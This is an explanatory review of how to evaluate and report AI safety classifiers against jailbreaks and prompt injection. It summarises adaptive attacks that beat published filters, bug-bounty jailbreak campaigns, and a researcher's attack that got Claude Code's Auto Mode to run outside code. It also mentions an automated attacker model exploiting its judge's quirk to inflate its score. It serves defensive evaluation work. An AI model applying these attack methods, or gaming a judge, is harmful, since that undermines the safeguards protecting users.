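*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind for language models, covering 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

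Four of the defences were filtering classifiers: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The team tested them on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents. In an automated search for injections that worked, a language model proposed candidates, the defended system processed them, and the model used the results to propose better ones. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

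PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections in the BELLS-O comparison, with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. The search used a different benchmark, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the search lowered detection. But a reader who had seen only the BELLS-O result would hardly have expected the result under search.

After each try, the search received the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, which many attackers would not. With the score, an attacker can tell when a failed attempt came close. This access is realistic for detectors that anyone can download, since an attacker can practise on a private copy without being flagged, but less realistic for a proprietary service that returns only a refusal.

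People did even better than the search. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text, and they beat every challenge. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, people succeeded on 100% and the search on 69%.

That comparison is between one algorithm and many participants. The 100% means that at least one participant beat each challenge, not that a typical participant could. It is still the relevant figure for a public product, which many people can also attack.

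Many of the successful injections read like routine workplace notes, so Nasr and colleagues argue that lowering the detectors' thresholds enough to catch them would also flag much more benign text. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks. They still consider filters a useful but limited part of a broader defence, because filters are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks.

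### Counting the effort an attack takes

If a determined attacker will eventually get through, it makes sense to measure how much work that takes. Cunningham and colleagues do this for four versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They paid red-teamers for jailbreaks that work across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. They count an attack as a serious vulnerability if it works on more than five of the eight questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

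Their main measure is serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The table adds a 95% interval for each rate, calculated from the counts.

| System | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
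| Final production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The paper reports that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt than the previous generation. If the two systems were equally robust, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of being in the exchange classifier, because it received 24.5% of the queries sent to the pair. The chance of it having two or fewer would then be about 25%. The data are compatible with anything from a twentyfold reduction in the vulnerability rate to a doubling.

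The same calculation for the final system gives about a 15% chance of one vulnerability or none. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old system, a result this good would occur about one time in 22. So exchange classifiers probably did help, but we can't rank the three newer systems from these counts.

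Even that conclusion assumes that the campaigns were comparable, but the protocol changed between them. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with grading criteria, and moved reward money from partial jailbreaks to universal ones. It also replaced API credits with access that used no credits. Red-teamers who don't have to ration their queries may send more low-effort attempts, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities found per query even if the classifier were no harder to beat.

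The team counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who might be using the programme for something other than red-teaming. This threshold would also exclude a skilled attacker who triggered few refusals.

Hours are closer to what an attacker spends, but they are easy to misread. The one person who found a serious vulnerability in the final system reported spending 30 hours on it, which leaves out the time spent by everyone who failed. All participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours, so the better estimate is one vulnerability per 1,736 hours. With only one success, the true average could be as low as about 310 hours.

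The systems also rank differently by time to discovery than by rate per query. Four attacks on the previous generation got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, and took an average of 27 hours to find. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. For the two-stage system, the average over all five serious vulnerabilities was 33 hours. These figures cover different kinds of success and very few cases, so they are best read as examples.

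The final system did well by any of these measures, since no participant found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. But the bounty on the two-stage system had also ended without a jailbreak that got it to answer every question in full detail. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The result of a bounty programme therefore depends on who takes part, so a paper should describe its attackers' skills and tools as well as their hours.

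This record looks much better than the record of the filters in "The Attacker Moves Second", partly because the attackers had a harder task. Participants in that paper's competition had to hijack an agent once per scenario, whereas Anthropic's red-teamers needed a single method that worked on most of eight questions. Anthropic's classifiers are also larger models and read the reply as well as the prompt.

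Testing should cover the whole deployed system. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is. A test that sends prompts directly to the classifier would miss these bugs.

### Claude Code's Auto Mode

In August 2026, two tests of Claude Code's Auto Mode gave attack success rates of 0% and about 67%. This setting replaces most requests for the user's permission with a classifier that checks each action before the agent takes it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or either of the two other Claude models tested.

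Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi) published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), which tested whether the 0% would hold up against a targeted attack. Starting from a request to summarise a web page, he got Claude Code to run his code on the user's machine. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, two versions of the attack each succeeded in three of five runs, and a third succeeded in four of five.

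Neither result is wrong. Rehberger's attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios, and his 10 successes in 15 runs estimate how reliable that attack is (95% interval 38% to 88%), not what share of attacks in general would succeed. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes him as calling the results representative of a motivated attack "but not comprehensive".

The 0% is weaker evidence than it seems. The testers had optimised their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so the attacks were not adapted to the newer models or the classifier. The 720 attempts were also not independent, because they came from only 72 scenarios. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, but zero in 72 scenarios shows only that fewer than about 4% of similar scenarios would work.

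The third reason is that the attacks rarely succeeded even without the classifier. With permission checks switched off, their average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The test is therefore good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but almost no evidence about Auto Mode. The same attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex coding tool, 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's own automatic reviewer, so they did test that reviewer.

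The two Auto Mode tests are also not fully comparable. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack isn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never follows a malicious instruction from the page. The attack exploits the environment Claude works in. A benchmark of prompt injections could reasonably leave it out, but the attack still lets someone else run code on the user's machine. A deployment claim should name the harm that the classifier is meant to prevent, such as an outsider running code, so that it covers every route to that harm.

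Willison also points out harmful false positives. In a few runs, Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to stop the malicious program, but Auto Mode blocked the command.

Anthropic had said in its announcement that Auto Mode doesn't eliminate risk. Its main claim was that Auto Mode is safer than the average user. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, people rejected a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Rehberger's attack doesn't contradict that claim. When he reported it, Anthropic told him the product was working as designed and, in his paraphrase, that the classifier was a best-effort measure, not a security guarantee.

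Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, was closer to an adaptive test. Apollo inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

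Anthropic also reports that the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this figure includes the attacks it had used to improve the classifier. The results on the unseen attacks are better evidence that the fix works more generally. They would be even more convincing if Apollo had designed new attacks after studying the improved classifier, and if the announcement had included the false-positive rate before and after the change.

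### Getting past the guard and achieving the aim

An attack can get past a classifier and still fail if the model behind it refuses. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often attacks get past its guardrail separately from how often they succeed. The guardrail has a language model grade how malicious a prompt is and bases its score on the probabilities of the possible grades. The table gives averages over six kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3-8B.

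| Guardrail | Attacks that passed the guardrail | Attacks that achieved their aim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 93.7% | 9.5% |
| Llama Guard, checking prompts | 70.1% | 9.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 40.7% | 2.7% |
| SelfGrader | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| QGuard | 0% | 0% |

A paper that reported only the last column could say that Llama Guard kept attack success below 10%. But the unguarded model did nearly as well, and Llama Guard let through 70% of the attacks. With the same guard in front of a more compliant model, more attacks would succeed. The first column is a better measure of the guard, and the second of the whole system.

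QGuard has a perfect score in both columns because it blocks nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues report that its false-positive rate is close to 100%, so they exclude QGuard from their main comparison. They found a milder version of the same effect when they removed part of SelfGrader, which normally combines a grade for how malicious a prompt is with one for how harmless it is. Without the harmlessness grade, fewer attacks got through (1.2% instead of 2.5%), but the false-positive rate rose from 1.9% to 29.3%.

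The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded is usually another language model, and it can also be wrong. An automated search will exploit the judge's mistakes as readily as the classifier's. Nasr and colleagues saw the attacking model in one experiment raise its score by exploiting a known quirk of language models, so the higher score gave no information about the defence. They checked all of their reported attacks by hand.

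### What counts as adaptive

Almost every recent paper on a safety classifier includes a section on adaptive attacks, but papers use "adaptive" to describe very different tests. Zhang and colleagues call an attack adaptive if it uses feedback from the target model. Three of their four adaptive attacks are general-purpose methods that revise a jailbreak when it fails. This is a harder test than a fixed set of attacks. Llama Guard's average attack success rate was 40 percentage points higher than SelfGrader's under these attacks, compared with 9 points on the fixed and model-specific attacks in the table. But the three general-purpose methods were not designed to exploit how SelfGrader works.

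The fourth attack comes closer. It searches for text that pushes a model towards the grade "0", and it never succeeded against SelfGrader. Text that drew a 0 on both scales would leave the combined score in the middle, because 0 means safe on the maliciousness scale but dangerous on the harmlessness scale. An attacker who had read the paper would presumably choose a different target. The test also covered only 100 harmful requests, so even with no successes, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 3%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks may target the grading prompt or the scores directly.

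Even an attack that researchers modify for a particular defence can be too weak to test it. JBShield, a detector that reads a model's activations, flags a prompt only when a signal for toxic content and a signal for jailbreaking are both high. Its developers modified a standard attack to change these signals and reported a success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) used an attack tailored more closely to the detector. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% of the time in the most successful one. Against the full system, which is also designed to steer the model back to safe behaviour, it succeeded up to 30.7% of the time.

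Derya and Sunar built three versions of their attack, each designed to fix the weaknesses of the last. Simpler variants didn't consistently get past the detector. If they had stopped at the first version, they might well have confirmed the original result. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the paper shows how hard the attackers tried and what they changed after each failure.

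They then built a detector, which had an AUC of 0.99 against the attack that broke JBShield. This was a static test of the new detector, because they had designed the attack to beat a different defence. So they also attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. This is a much better evaluation than most new detectors get, but the same two people built the defence and the attack, so the 7% is best read as a lower limit on an outsider's potential success rate.

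A useful way to check whether an attack is adaptive is to ask whether the attackers would have acted differently against another defence. If not, the test is static with respect to the defence used, however much feedback the attack uses.

### Are such attackers realistic?

Developers sometimes object, with some justification, that no real attacker has unlimited computing power, perfect knowledge of the defence and endless tries. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. An operator therefore can't use their success rates to estimate how many of this week's attackers will succeed. Many of those attackers will copy an old jailbreak from a forum, and a static test that includes it is a reasonable guide to how they will do.

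The human results are harder to dismiss. Prizes in the competition averaged $500 per challenge, and participants beat every challenge. Rehberger was one researcher attacking a product that anyone can use. An attacker also doesn't need to know much about the defence. MELON, one of the 12 defences, looks for injections by running the agent a second time with a different task and comparing the agent's actions in the two runs. The search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about how it works, and 95% of the time with full information.

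A skilled person can also spend a month finding a jailbreak and then publish it, so that thousands of people can use it without repeating the work. The operator may patch it quickly, but only after learning that it exists. Finding attacks will also probably take less effort over time. The search in "The Attacker Moves Second" relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and developers have released much stronger models since. Defenders can use stronger models too, but they usually run them on every exchange, whereas an attacker needs to succeed only once.

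The weight given to the worst case should depend on the harm. If a classifier blocks spam or insults, the operator cares about the total amount that gets through, so an average over realistic attackers is the right measure. If it blocks help with biological weapons, a single success by a capable person could matter more than all the attempts it stops.

A developer who thinks an attack budget is unrealistic can state a smaller one and limit the claim to it. For example, a paper can legitimately claim that no attacker succeeded within 200 queries per goal when they could see only refusals, and this may be sufficient for an operator who closes accounts after 20 flags. Plotting the success rate against the number of queries is even better, because each operator can then find the rate at the budget they consider realistic. If the curve is still rising at the end, the attackers stopped too early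 to show what the classifier can withstand.

### What to report

A paper that claims robustness should give the following details of its adaptive test.

- What the attackers knew. They may have had the model's weights, a description of the defence, or only the product. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers about every defence in the system.
- What feedback they got after each try, such as a confidence score, a verdict or just the reply.
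- Their budget in people, hours, queries and computation, including the effort of those who failed. For human attackers, the paper should also describe their skills and rewards.
- The number of tries per goal, with success rates both per try and per goal.
- Whether the attack achieved its aim, who or what judged this, and how many attacks passed the classifier but failed afterwards.
- The success rate of the same attacks with the classifier switched off.
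- The false-positive rate on benign traffic at exactly the threshold that the attackers faced.

The success rate per try can be very different from the success rate per goal. In the Trajectory Labs test, GPT-5.6 Sol's published rate of 5.83% corresponds to 42 successes in 720 tries, with ten tries for each of 72 scenarios. Those successes could come from as few as 5 scenarios or as many as 42, so the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds at least once in ten tries could be anywhere from 7% to 58%.

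Reporting the false-positive rate at the same threshold as the attack success rate stops an author from using one threshold to show few false alarms and another to show few successful attacks. If the developers retrain the classifier or change its threshold after the test, they need to measure both rates again.

A report might read as follows, with invented numbers: "Six professional testers spent 400 hours attacking the live system. They knew its design but saw only its replies. They pursued 50 goals with up to 500 tries each, and achieved 9 (18%, 95% interval 9% to 31%). Without the classifier, they achieved 44. At the same threshold, the classifier flagged 0.08% of 50,000 benign exchanges." The 18% would look worse than the near-zero rates in many papers, but it would be far more useful to an operator.

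Small teams can't always afford professional testers. Nasr and colleagues suggest that academic authors first try to break their own defence by hand, since they know best where it is likely to be weak. They also recommend releasing the code and an easy way for others to try attacks.

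## How to write the results table and judge someone else's

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests reading AI safety evaluations the way scientists read papers in a journal club, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Safety classifier papers mostly make four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Least evidence required | Wording it permits |
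|---|---|---|
| Ranks better on this dataset | AUC for both detectors on the same test items, with an interval for the difference | "A ranks attacks above benign items more often than B on dataset D" |
| Usable at this false-alarm budget | A threshold fixed in advance, a realized FPR on the operator's kind of traffic whose upper limit is within the budget, and the detection rate at that threshold | "On a week of traffic from service S, A flagged 0.07% of benign exchanges and caught 62% of our test attacks" |
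| Works on new attack types | Detection rates, at the same fixed threshold, for families that played no part in training or tuning | "A caught 21% and 60% of attacks in two families absent from its training" |
| Withstands attackers who adapt | Attacks tuned against this detector, with the attackers' budget, their success rate with and without the detector, and the FPR at the same threshold | "Six testers with 300 hours achieved 14 of 40 goals" |

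A claim that one detector has a higher AUC than another needs an interval for the difference, because the detectors' separate intervals can overlap even when one is reliably better on the same items. An author can resample the test items many times, compute both AUCs on each resample, and report the range of the differences.

Each claim needs its own evidence. In *Who Guards the Guard?*, Quincozes, Souza and colleagues compared firewalls that protect an agent's tools. They recorded no successful attacks in 228 runs during development, but attacks succeeded 54.76% of the time on a separate, frozen test set. Fomin acknowledges in *When Benchmarks Lie* that testing on unseen datasets doesn't establish the fourth claim either.

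A careful claim can fit in one sentence. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations, and in the same sentence they give the false-positive rate and name a stronger classifier as the judge of what counts as harmful.

### A completed table

Suppose the example service uses a hypothetical detector and refuses any exchange the detector flags. The operator will accept 1,000 wrongful refusals a day, which is an FPR of 0.1%. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

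| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Detector and role | Version 1.2; scores each exchange, and a flag means refusal |
| Benign traffic | Random sample of 100,000 exchanges from one week, duplicates kept; reviewers read all 77 flagged exchanges and found 6 attacks |
| Threshold | 0.93, set on 100,000 exchanges from the week before to keep the FPR under 0.1% with 95% confidence, then frozen |
| Realized FPR | 71 of 99,994, or 0.071% (0.055% to 0.090%); about 710 wrongful refusals a day |
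| FPR on benign security questions | 9 of 300, or 3.0% (1.4% to 5.6%) |
| FPR in languages other than English | 14 of 12,000, or 0.12% (0.06% to 0.20%) |
| Detection: role-play jailbreaks | 176 of 200, or 88% (83% to 92%) |
| Detection: injections in web pages | 158 of 200, or 79% (73% to 84%) |
| Detection: encoded requests, not in training | 120 of 200, or 60% (53% to 67%) |
| Detection: requests split into parts, not in training | 42 of 200, or 21% (16% to 27%) |
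| Mean detection over the four families | 62% |
| Precision at base rates of 1 in 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 | 47%, 8% and 0.9% |
| AUC | 0.970 (0.964 to 0.976) |
| Adaptive test | Six testers, 300 hours, up to 200 tries per goal; they knew the design but saw only replies, and achieved 14 of 40 goals (35%, 21% to 52%) |
| Same test without the detector | 33 of 40 goals |
| Delay | Median 45 ms, 99th percentile 180 ms, at normal load |
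| Cost | $40 per million exchanges |

An abstract could sum this up as follows: "At a threshold fixed in advance, the detector wrongly refused 0.071% of benign exchanges (95% interval 0.055% to 0.090%) in a week of one chat service's traffic. At the same threshold, it caught 21% to 88% of attacks, depending on the attack family, across four families, two of them absent from its training. Six testers with 300 hours achieved 14 of 40 attack goals against it, compared with 33 of 40 without it."

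The abstract leaves out the AUC, which would be of little use to an operator, and the 62% mean, which depends on weighting the four families equally. If every attacker switched to splitting requests, detection would fall to 21%, and precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would fall from 8% to about 3%.

The table supports a claim that the detector is usable within the 0.1% budget, because even the upper limit of the FPR is 0.090%. But it doesn't support that claim for a service whose users mostly ask about computer security, because the detector would refuse about one in 33 of their harmless questions.

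A reader can also check the rows against each other. Six attacks among 77 flags is a precision of about 8%, which matches the precision calculated for a base rate of 1 in 10,000. With so few attacks, the interval runs from about 3% to 16%, so the match is only a rough check. But if reviewers had found 60 attacks, either the base rate or one of the error rates would have to be badly wrong.

### What to put first when something is short

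A table with room for only one line per detector should give the realized FPR, the detection rates for the mean and worst families, and the adaptive success rate with its budget. The other rows can go in an appendix. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a guardrail model, fits more into its results table than most papers do by printing both error rates in brackets under the F1 scores for three of its test sets. On one set of inputs, Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 of 0.72 and Llama Guard 4 12B has 0.78, but the bracketed rates show that Llama Guard 4 flags 24% of benign items, against 8% for Llama Guard 3. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms would probably prefer Llama Guard 3 despite its lower F1.

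The same table has a delay column and one-line footnotes about the test data. According to one, at least 27.1% of a Russian injection set overlaps with training data. According to another, the Russian and English injection sets are translations of the same 4,417 items, so good results on both aren't two independent successes.

An author with few benign items should narrow the claim before accepting weaker evidence for it. Three hundred benign items can support a claim about a 1% FPR at best. More benign traffic is usually the easiest data to collect next. When there are few attacks, the counts for each attack family matter more than the percentages, because readers can't mistake "3 of 8" for a precise rate.

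Adaptive testing usually costs the most, but a paper that skips it can still make the first three claims. Automated attacks are becoming a better substitute for paid testers. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people clearly beat the automated search. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. But Anthropic judged its own system, and a university group couldn't assume that a public attack tool would do as well.

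An academic group without production traffic can honestly claim that its detector ranks better on named datasets and that it catches a stated share of attacks from families absent from its training data. The group can also report a realized FPR on a public collection of real users' prompts, such as WildChat, if it names the collection. It can make a conditional forecast, such as "if an operator's benign traffic resembles WildChat and one exchange in 10,000 is an attack, about 8% of flags will be correct." It can't claim that the detector is ready for deployment, but releasing the detector with a script for setting the threshold would let an operator test its readiness on the operator's own traffic.

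Comparisons with other groups' detectors need care. Constellation Network, which sells an injection detector, chose one threshold for all its test datasets, capping the FPR at 1%. This is much closer to deployment than choosing a threshold for each dataset. For comparisons with rivals, it reset its threshold to match each rival's published FPR. That is fair if both rates were measured on the same benign items. If the rival measured its 1% on harder items, matching it would hold the two detectors to different standards.

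### Auditing Llama Prompt Guard 2

Meta released Llama Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025 as part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of defences for AI agents. It has versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, it flags explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to succeed.

An audit should first establish which version of the classifier was tested. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports that Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90% of attacks but flagged 69% of benign documents. That was the 2024 model, so the result doesn't show how its successor performs. The two are easy to confuse because the successor also has an 86M version. Jacob and colleagues also tested the 2024 model.

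Two independent tests cover Prompt Guard 2 itself. Fomin ran the 86M model on his pool of public datasets. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, tested Prompt Guard 2 on injections that lie dormant until the user says or does something specific.

| Row | Status | What Meta published | What the independent tests add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and role | Filled | Two sizes, with a stated scope | Nothing |
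| Benign traffic | Partly filled | A private benchmark, built from datasets not used in training | About 41,000 public prompts and emails (Fomin) |
| Threshold | Partly filled | Tuned to give a 1% FPR, but no value in the model card | The default is much stricter than 1% on one dataset (Szczepaniak and colleagues) |
| Realized FPR | Missing | 1% is the target | 0.4% (Fomin); 0.08% (Szczepaniak and colleagues) |
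| Detection by family | Missing | 97.5% overall, in English | Jailbreaks 48.5%, indirect injections 37.3% (Fomin); dormant injections 13.6% (Szczepaniak and colleagues) |
| Precision | Missing | Nothing | Can be calculated from the error rates |
| AUC | Filled, without an interval | 0.998 in English, 0.995 in several languages | 0.93 on dormant injections (Szczepaniak and colleagues) |
| Adaptive test | Missing | A warning that attackers may adapt | Nothing |
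| Delay | Filled | 92.4 ms for 512 tokens on an A100 chip | Nothing |
| Cost | Partly filled | The smaller model cuts compute costs by 75% | Nothing |

The AUC and detection figures are for the 86M model. The model card is better than most in giving recall at a 1% FPR next to the AUC. The AUCs alone would have hidden most of the new version's improvement on Meta's benchmark, where AUC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998 but recall rose from 21.2% to 97.5%.

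The new version's 97.5% recall is still hard to apply to a deployment. At the same FPR, the first version's recall was 71% in Meta's earlier test, 21.2% in the model card and 12.8% in Jacob and colleagues' test, so the new version's recall will probably vary a lot between tests too. Even if it stayed at 97.5%, only about 1% of flags on the example service would be correct.

The sample code in the model card picks whichever label scores higher, which is a threshold of 0.5. But according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the LlamaFirewall paper, Meta tuned the threshold to get a 1% FPR. A developer who copies the sample code will therefore run the detector at a threshold for which the card reports no error rates.

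Long inputs make the FPR even harder to interpret. The model reads at most 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and Meta advises splitting longer texts and scanning every segment. If the 1% applied to each segment and errors were independent, a benign document of ten segments would have about a 10% chance of being flagged at least once. The card doesn't give an FPR for whole documents.

Meta also tested the detector in working agents, on AgentDojo. The model card lists an "APR" of 81.2% "@ 3% utility reduction" for the 86M model. APR evidently stands for attack prevention rate. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without a defence and 3.3% of the time with Prompt Guard 2, a reduction of 81%. The 81.2% is therefore the relative reduction in attack success, not a detection rate or the share of attacks that failed. That share was 96.7% with Prompt Guard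 2 and already 82.4% without a defence.

The independent tests are most useful for filling in the missing rows. At the rates Fomin measured for jailbreaks, the example service would catch about 48 attacks a day and raise about 4,000 false alarms, for a precision of 1.2%. He also found that the detector caught 36.7% of plainly harmful requests, but this shouldn't count against it, because Meta built it to detect attempts to override instructions.

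Readers can use Szczepaniak and colleagues' results to tell a bad threshold from bad ranking. Under the equal-spread assumption, the AUC of 0.93 implies an effect size of 2.1, and the default operating point (13.6% detection at 0.08% FPR) implies nearly the same, so the default threshold is very strict on this data. Relaxing it would help only to a limited extent, because none of the three off-the-shelf detectors in the study caught more than 52.7% of dormant injections at a 1% FPR.

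*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) calls Prompt Guard 2 a "universal jailbreak detector" with "clear state of the art performance". The published evidence supports "state of the art" if it means that the detector beat the five others in Meta's AgentDojo comparison in April 2025. The evidence doesn't support "universal", and the detector caught 48.5% of Fomin's jailbreaks, which counts against that claim.

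Meta's documentation page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, calls the model a "drop-in replacement" for the first version in all use cases. The software may well be interchangeable, but an operator who had set the first version's threshold to 0.99988 to get a 1% FPR would need to choose a new threshold for the second. The same page recommends fine-tuning on the application's own data, which would again require a new threshold and new measurements.

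Meta deserves credit for releasing the weights, which let outsiders fill in the missing rows. Outsiders could not do this for a classifier that exists only inside a company's product.

### Three sources of guidance

Medicine has the most developed standard. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 essential items for papers on the accuracy of diagnostic tests. Like safety classifiers, these tests have a threshold, two error rates and a dependence on how common the condition is. Authors must describe the test's intended use and clinical role, and say whether they planned data collection before or after running the tests. They must also say whether they chose the cut-off in advance, and report the full table of results against the reference standard and the uncertainty of each accuracy estimate. Nearly all of this applies directly to safety classifiers. The main gap is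 that STARD has nothing like an adaptive test with a budget, because diseases don't deliberately change to evade a test.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* starts from an attacker. It sets out five steps for companies that build frontier models:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the company is assuming.
2. Describe the planned safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access at all.
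3. Gather evidence, such as red-teaming and tests on existing datasets, and use third parties to collect or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.

Steps 1 and 4 would improve most classifier papers. A results table is out of date once attackers or the model change, so it should include its date and when the operator will repeat the tests. But the summary of the five steps doesn't mention false positives, and a classifier that refused every request could satisfy the requirement to prevent misuse. The AI Security Institute has since published an example safety case, a structured argument that a system's safeguards are sufficient, in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

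Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covers how to design, run and report evaluations of a model's behaviour. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. By that definition, a classifier's detection rate is only a partial measure, which is a good reason to report whether attacks achieved their aim. The definition helps less with choosing a threshold, since a model's replies don't usually have one.

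STARD is the best starting point for a paper about a single classifier, but the paper also needs to meet the institute's attacker and reassessment requirements. A company deciding whether to release a model needs the institute's broader process, because a classifier is only one of its safeguards.

### The case against long checklists

A checklist can burden small groups most, since a doctoral student can't assign someone else to fill in 30 items, as a company can. It can also reward authors for mentioning a topic instead of handling it well. Authors who complete the STARD checklist typically write down where each item appears. In one completed copy, the entry for the test's intended use is "37-55", a range of line numbers that a reviewer can use to find the description but not to judge its quality.

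Running more tests doesn't necessarily make an evaluation more relevant. Constellation Network ran ten diagnostics on its detector, most with a numerical pass mark. They include useful checks, such as leaving out whole datasets and looking for near-duplicates, but none tests the detector against an attacker. "Adversarial validation", despite its name, usually means training a model to tell two datasets apart.

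These are good arguments for keeping the required list short and tying it to the claim. A paper that claims only better ranking needs the AUC comparison and a description of the data, and an editor shouldn't demand a delay figure or a red-team exercise from it. A paper that claims its classifier is ready for deployment takes on the longer list by making that claim.

Filling in the table also takes less work than the number of rows suggests. In the completed table, one run on benign traffic and one on the attacks supply the error rates, the precision figures and the AUC. Only the production sample, the reading of flags and the adaptive test take much extra work. Authors who can't do one of these should be free to write "not measured" and narrow the claim, and reviewers shouldn't reject the paper for the empty row. Otherwise, authors have an incentive to fill the row with a weak test.

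Reviewers can discourage box-ticking by using the reported numbers instead of just checking that they are present. In ten minutes with a calculator, a reviewer can convert the FPR into false alarms per day, recompute precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and work out how many benign examples were misclassified at the threshold used for the headline detection rate. If only two or three were, the reviewer should ask for more benign data before asking for another row in the table.
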